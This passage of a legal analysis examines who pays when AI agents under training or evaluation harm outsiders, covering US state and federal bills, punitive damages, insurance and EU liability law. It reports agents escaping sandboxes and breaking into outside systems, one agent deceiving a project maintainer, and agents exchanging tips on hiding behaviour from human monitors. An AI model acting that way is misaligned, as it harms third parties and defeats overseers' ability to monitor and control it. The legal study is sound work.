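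Neither the Rhode Island bill nor the New York bill makes release a condition of liability. Both define a developer as a person who performs the initial training, a definition that fits even if the agent is never released. But the drafters seem to have had customers in mind, and the bills' conditions about users work badly when an agent has no users.

Before a model is released, its only users are usually the developer's own staff. Read literally, the Rhode Island bill would remove the developer's strict liability whenever those staff had been negligent, which is when a victim most deserves it. But a court would probably read "user" as someone other than the developer. An outside evaluator such as Irregular is more plainly a user, so if a jury found Irregular negligent, Anthropic might escape strict liability. The victim would then have to sue Irregular or prove that Anthropic had also been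 negligent.

New York's version applies only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated the conduct. Since July 2026, any tester could anticipate that a hacking agent might attack an outsider. Each published incident would therefore make the bill less likely to cover the next one. A developer could also argue that a model halfway through its training run has not yet passed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

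| Measure | Effect | Whose harm | Unreleased agents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Bars one argument | Any claimant's | Covered | In force |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Developer liable without fault | Anyone's | Probably covered, but the user condition causes difficulty | Apparently not passed |
| New York A 8833 | Developer of a very large model liable without fault | Non-users' | Probably covered once training passes the threshold, with a similar difficulty | Apparently not passed |
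| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot provider liable without fault | Users' | Of little use, since there are no customers | In committee in mid-November |

BillTrack50, a database of legislation, listed the New York bill as still in committee in January 2026 and showed a similar status for the Rhode Island bill in April. Unless they pass first, both bills will lapse when newly elected legislatures meet in January 2027.

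### The case for strict liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil of Touro University supported Rhode Island's 2025 bill, saying that when developers take risks with other people's safety, current laws "don't always hold them accountable" (Belmore (2025)). Weil's 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American law developed from *Rylands v Fletcher*. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the usual example.

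The economic argument concerns the risk that remains after a company has been careful. In the invented example of the test environment, isolation cost $200,000 and cut the chance of a $30 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. A developer that pays for isolation is not negligent, so strangers bear the remaining expected loss of $150,000 (0.5% of $30 million). Strict liability would shift that loss to the developer and raise its total testing cost to $350,000. If the tests were worth $300,000 to the developer, it would run them under a negligence rule and cancel them under strict liability. Cancelling is the right result if nobody else benefits from the tests, because they cost more than they are worth.

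But the most serious objection is that other people often do benefit from safety tests. Suppose the same tests would reveal a danger to the public and were worth $1 million to society. Strict liability would then stop tests that ought to go ahead, because the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan has a related worry about developers looking less carefully for risks. Instead of cancelling, though, a developer can simulate the outside world, as AISI now does in some tests, which reduces both the danger and the damages it might owe.

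Some state bills try to answer the objection with safe harbours for companies that follow a recognised method of managing risk, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. A safe harbour encourages testing, but if an accident happens, whoever the agent attacked bears the loss.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), an American nonprofit's summary of model legislation, adds that victims can't prove negligence when they can't see the developer's design and safety decisions. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives a partial answer in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, saying that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A court could draw the same inference when an agent breaks into a stranger's server during a supposedly sealed test.

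The institute's bill would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. None of the known incidents came close to that scale, but the bill counts damage over any twelve-month period, so many smaller intrusions by one model could in theory add up. The bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, which would protect an evaluator from paying the developer's share. It is unclear how the bill applies to training, since the summary refers in one place to companies that "develop and release" models and in another treats development itself as ultra-hazardous.

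Courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they would hesitate if they saw AI as socially useful. They also have precedent for refusing it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. A judge could reason the same way about Anthropic's incidents, which the company believes isolation would have prevented. None of them caused physical harm, which is another reason a court might not impose strict liability.

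Calo also thinks negligence can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The incidents partly support that view, because developers and AISI have published so much about their own mistakes that breach may be the easiest element to prove. Financial loss is harder to recover, and strict liability would not change that unless the legislature expressly provided for it. A victim might gain more from a statute that made the cost of responding to an intrusion recoverable in negligence than from strict liability.

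### Punitive damages for a disaster that has not happened

Ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. A company that causes a $1 trillion loss might already have gone bankrupt at $100 billion, so the rest costs it nothing. Weil proposes charging companies for this uninsurable risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that arise from the same kind of risk-taking.

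A simplified version of the calculation uses four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a training run causes the disaster, *L* the size of the loss, *A* the most that the developer and its insurers could pay, and *q* the chance that the run causes a smaller accident that reaches a court. The punitive award *D* that makes the developer face the whole risk is:

D = p × (L − A) ÷ q

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *p* is 1 in 100,000, *L* is $1 trillion, *A* is $10 billion and *q* is 1 in 100. The unpayable part of the risk is then $9.9 million per run, and the award in each smaller accident would have to be $990 million.

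American courts could not make such an award under present law. California, for example, allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the victim's actual damages would be valid. If the smaller accident cost its victim $1 million, the ratio here would be 990 to 1. The Court did uphold a ratio of about 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and Weil's damages mostly concern such people.

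The figures are also guesses. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, the award would be $9.9 billion, and no expert could tell a jury with confidence which estimate was right. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records for small accidents, but a developer facing $990 million per incident would have a strong reason not to.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also favours requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Without it, a start-up with $5 million in assets has little reason to worry about the other $25 million of a $30 million loss. With full insurance, the premium reflects the entire loss. If isolation cut the risk of that loss from 2% to 0.5%, the insurer could charge $450,000 less, which would more than pay for the isolation.

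This works only if insurers sell the cover and know how to price it. A law requiring cover that nobody sold would amount to a ban on training. Insurers have few past accidents to learn from, and one evaluator's mistake can produce claims against several clients at once. Some insurers have begun to withdraw. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies already offered little help, because they typically cover injury and damage to tangible property and exclude electronic data. Cyber policies vary more, but many focus on attacks against the policyholder rather than attacks by its software.

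Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act, as later amended, requires operators of large reactors to buy the private insurance available and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. It also caps their total liability. A scheme like this for AI would answer the objection that strict liability exposes developers to unlimited claims, but victims of the worst accidents would have to ask Congress for compensation above the cap.

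### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress had passed no law on liability for agents by December 2026. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, largely in response to stories of chatbots harming young users, but it is not known to have passed either chamber. The bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers on grounds such as defective design or inadequate warnings. A stranger hurt by an agent that nobody had sold or supplied would have trouble bringing such a claim.

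Later proposals deal more directly with these incidents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in autumn 2026 to make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking under criminal and civil law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Covering operators matters because an evaluator may be running the agent when it escapes. The bill's effect on training accidents would depend on the state of mind it requires. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty as under existing law if they had to prove that a person intended the intrusion. If the bill did not require intent, a company could commit a serious crime without any employee knowing.

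According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill on 7 October called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties, whom product-based bills tend to leave out, to sue AI developers. Neither proposal is known to have become law.

Four months earlier, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had released a different draft, which would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

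Under that wording, New York's liability bill would be at considerable risk of pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override it, because it applies only to developers and identifies them by how much computing they used in training. AB 316 is safer because it applies to anyone who uses AI and limits what defendants can argue in court. Ordinary negligence law is safer still because it existed long before AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

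### What states require developers to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but neither compensates victims. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislators gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) states that it creates no private right to sue. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the act applies from 1 January 2027, so it does not cover the incidents of 2026.

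Both laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way, and most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. In New York a catastrophe means more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the known incidents meets that test. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

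Johnston is probably right, although one part of the definition is arguable. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The researchers who studied the German wiki found agents exchanging tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. A regulator could call that deception of the developer, but would still have to show the link to catastrophe, which is hard because the agents were trying to cheat on search tasks. Mythos 5 deceived a project's maintainer, not Anthropic, so its conduct in AISI's test falls outside this part of the definition.

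These laws miss the incidents because their threshold for harm is too high, not because they exclude training. New York's definition of a developer includes a company that has only begun to train a large model, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Lowering the threshold would therefore cover many training accidents without changing who must report. Even then, the reports would go to a state office and be exempt from public records requests, so a victim might never see them.

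The published frameworks could be more useful in court. Large developers must explain in them how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and a claimant could cite a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a similar law that adds compulsory outside audits from 2028. If claimants can obtain the audit reports, they will depend less on what a developer chooses to disclose.

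## European Union: product liability and the withdrawn AI liability directive

In 2024 the EU adopted strict liability for software, which is still only a proposal in Rhode Island and New York. The EU law protects only individuals, and covers only products that somebody has supplied or put to use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had also proposed making it easier to prove claims over careless use of AI, but it withdrew that proposal in October 2025. A company hacked by an agent under training therefore has to rely mainly on national tort law.

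### Liability without fault for software

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) contains the new rule, which member states must write into their own law. The directive replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover any of that summer's incidents.

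A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and a company that develops AI systems counts as a manufacturer. According to the recitals, introductory passages that help courts interpret the text, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Given that wording, the autonomy defence would be unlikely to succeed.

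The Directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once claimants have shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material, including documents it must compile specially. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply with the order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

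Courts also presume causation when the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that the defect or effect is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. They would suit a case about an agent, because the claimant could obtain the transcripts and would not have to explain how a neural network chose its target.

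Only individuals, and insurers and others who take over their claims or bring claims on their behalf, can seek compensation. They can claim for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves.

Suppose a defective agent that is already on sale ruins a freelance photographer's laptop, which she uses for both work and family life. A new laptop costs €1,200, recovering her family photographs costs €600 and reshooting her clients' pictures costs €9,000. She can claim for the laptop and the family photographs, which is €1,800 of the €10,800. If a photography company had owned the laptop and the files, it could have claimed nothing, because it is not an individual. Hugging Face and the organisations that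 Anthropic's models entered would be excluded for the same reason.

### A developer that has sold nothing

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, in the course of business. A developer that is still training an agent usually hasn't supplied it to anyone. If the developer sends an unreleased model to an evaluator in the EU, a claimant could argue that this counts as supplying it, since the definition covers products provided free of charge. The developer would answer that a sample sent for testing is not yet on the market.

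"Putting into service" is harder to rule out. It means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of business, if nobody has already placed it on the market. A company that makes a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A claimant could therefore argue that a developer uses its agent commercially whenever it gives the agent tools and a task. The developer would reply that training is part of making the agent, just as running an engine on a test bench is part of making a car.

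The developer has the better argument. The recitals mention lifts, machinery and medical devices as products that may enter service without first reaching the market. These are finished products doing the job they were built for. An unreleased agent that writes software for the developer's own staff is closer to those examples. Evaluating a finished model falls in between.

The first use must also be in the EU. If the training run takes place on American machines and only the victim's server is in Austria, a court could find this requirement met only by treating the agent's access to that server as use in the EU, which stretches the definition.

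Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports another possible defence, raised by the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel. A manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will, and Gori asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it had not wanted this. The recital on this defence is fairly narrow, because it requires "a person other than themselves" to have caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. That would cover a thief who copied a model's weights, but not an agent that found its own way out, because an agent is not a person.

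### Retrained models and faulty sandboxes

Developers often keep training a model after its release. Under the Directive, a substantial modification can turn a product into a new one. If the modification comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning, the recitals treat the product as supplied when the change is made. If a released agent learns from its work for customers and starts deleting strangers' files, its developer cannot escape liability by showing that the agent was safe at release.

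If the developer instead trains a separate copy while customers go on using the old version, the copy probably remains outside the Directive until the developer releases it or puts it into service. A claimant might cite the recital on continuous learning and argue that each round of training supplies a new product. But that reading would cover nearly every training run on an existing model, and the recital seems to concern products that people already have.

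Evaluations of released models raise a closer question, because a claimant can point out that the developer has already placed the model on the market. According to HSF Kramer, the models in the Hugging Face intrusion were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, both with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks. The developer of a released model would say that the version without safeguards is a different product, which no customer received. This argument is persuasive if the missing safeguards explain the harm, but less so if the released version would have done the same.

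A victim might instead sue the company that sold the developer a faulty sandbox. That company has placed a product on the market, and courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. If an escaped agent destroyed someone's private files, that person could therefore have a claim against the seller, provided the seller had supplied the sandbox in the EU. The seller could not reduce the compensation by blaming the developer or by relying on the liability cap in its licence. JFrog would have a better defence than most sellers because Artifactory's purpose is not to contain agents. Much sandbox software is free and open-source, and the Directive excludes such software unless somebody develops or supplies it commercially.

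The same rule could shift the loss onto a company that the agent attacked. Suppose an agent under training exploits a flaw in a photo-storage app and erases a family's pictures. The family can sue the app's maker if the flaw made the app less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker must then pay in full despite the agent's role, and can recover from the agent's developer only if national law allows it. The Directive's own right of recourse applies between companies that are liable under it, and the developer of an unreleased agent probably is not.

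### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the aim was to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The proposal would have left national tort law in place but changed how claimants could prove their case.

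The withdrawn directive's main device was a presumption of causation. The claimant first had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and that something the AI system did, or failed to do, had caused that damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's behaviour, the court would presume that it had, and the defendant would have to disprove it. For AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link between the breach and the system's behaviour.

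Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. If a company had refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty.

Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, planned to finish work on it by February 2026, and that a consultation opened on 3 February 2025. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised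 European regulation of AI, and that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

Parliament was divided. Its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October, and in December the legal affairs committee voted against suing the Commission over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

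The proposal would have given a hacked company only modest help. It covered companies as well as individuals, and its presumption applied even if no one had sold the AI system. But a German firm that spent €40,000 on investigators after an agent broke into its systems would still have had to prove that the developer was careless and persuade a court that German law compensates that type of loss. The evidence rule might have been more useful, but it applied only to high-risk systems, which are mostly those for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It would usually not have covered a coding or hacking agent. A 2024 study for Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI.

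The presumption would have mattered most for accidents in training. Logs can show how an agent used a network connection that a tester left open, but it is much harder to prove that a badly designed reward led an agent to attack somebody. ROME's developers had full access to the system but did not show that mining had ever raised its reward. Under the proposal, a victim who had proved that the reward was carelessly designed could have asked the court to presume that the design led to the attack.

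### Strict liability for operators

In October 2020, two years before the Commission's much weaker proposal, a Parliament resolution drafted by Voss called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers wanted an exhaustive, regularly updated list of those systems, according to The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators*.

An operator was, broadly, anyone who had some control over the risk and benefited from the system, which would include a company training its own agent. Operators of listed systems would have needed insurance and could have avoided liability only for events beyond anyone's control. Parliament's text capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain economic losses. For other AI systems, operators would have been liable unless they proved that they were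 not at fault, and they could not have blamed the system's autonomy, a rule similar to the one California passed five years later in AB 316.

| Measure | Must the victim prove fault? | Can a company claim? | Agent under training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 plan | No | Yes, for damage to property and perhaps some economic losses | Covered in principle | Never became law |
| AI Liability Directive | Yes | Yes | Probably covered | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
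| Product Liability Directive | No, but must prove a defect | No | Probably excluded | Applies to products supplied after 9 December 2026 |

The idea returned in July 2025, when a study for the European Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. The study found that neither the new product liability rules nor the withdrawn AI Liability Directive dealt adequately with such systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that the study even described the withdrawn directive as worse than no legislation. A law limited to high-risk AI, like the withdrawn directive, would not cover most of the agents in these incidents.

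The incidents of 2026 brought further calls for legislation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak among the members who see gaps in the law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens asked the Commission to bring liability rules back in a debate on 22 October, and that van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison fits an agent under training less well because nobody has bought it, which is why her call to cover testing matters.

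Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more safety rules, but the AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended its withdrawal of the directive and had not proposed a replacement by early December.

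### The AI Act before a model's release

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for such work before release. The first exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. It is not clear that a test the developer meant to keep in a sandbox becomes real-world testing when the agent escapes. AISI's test, which deliberately allowed open internet access, would more plausibly count as real-world testing if it were repeated in the EU.

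Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gori pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around release, and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

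One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the duties as starting at a model's release but then requiring the developer to account for what happened earlier. This fits the wording, but it would exempt a developer that had an accident and abandoned the model, so an accident with a model like the unreleased one in Anthropic's tests might never become reportable. The Commission's reading avoids that result, though it leaves the exclusion with little effect for the largest models. The AI Office would have an easier case if the test involved a model already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work done before release.

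Even if the reporting duty applies, it covers only serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported that intrusion to the AI Office.

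OpenAI did not formally report an earlier incident at RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI's agents had used the registry in May 2026, and its operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had been seeking internet access for "harmless tasks" and that it was still investigating how its agents behave during training. Soares writes that OpenAI was required to report the incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* is more cautious, noting that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. The four-day registration freeze was a real disruption, but it is hard to call irreversible.

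Euractiv adds that OpenAI did not report the German wiki episode either, which conflicts with Fortune's account.

The Commission may soon have to defend its reading of the Act. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

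The maximum fine is 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with sales of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, far more than the A$198,000 at stake in Australia. The companies could object that the Commission gained its power to fine only on 2 August 2026, after the intrusions. The Commission would answer that the duties had applied for a year by then. None of the money would go to Hugging Face or any other victim, although an investigation's findings could help a victim prove carelessness in court.

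### What national law decides

The Product Liability Directive does not affect other claims under national law, including those based on fault or contract. What a company attacked by an agent under training can recover through those claims depends mainly on which country's law applies. In Germany, where purely financial loss is hard to recover, the firm that spent €40,000 on investigators would have to argue that the agent damaged its data or interfered with its business.

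A French firm would have an easier claim. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to pay for it, and French courts do not exclude purely financial loss as a category. The firm would have to prove that the developer was careless and that the loss was certain and followed directly from that carelessness. Invoices from investigators would be good evidence of the loss.

French law also makes people liable without fault for harm caused by things in their keeping, meaning things under their use, direction and control. In the *Franck* case (1941), France's highest civil court held that a doctor whose car had been stolen was no longer its keeper when the thief ran somebody over. A developer might argue that it had also lost control of its agent. The victim could answer that nobody had taken the agent away and that it was still running on the developer's machines. But French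 courts developed this rule for physical objects, and it is unsettled whether software counts as a thing.

Member states could also make AI operators strictly liable under national law. EU law stops them from adding stricter rules on defective products within the Directive's scope, but a rule about operators can rest on a different basis. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a patient was burned during surgery by a heated mattress that the hospital had used but not manufactured. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a French rule that made public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment.

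An evaluator that runs another company's agent resembles that hospital. A developer running its own agent is both user and manufacturer, so it could argue that the Directive already governs its liability. That argument would be hard to combine with a claim that it never put the agent into service, because member states are free to regulate agents outside the Directive.
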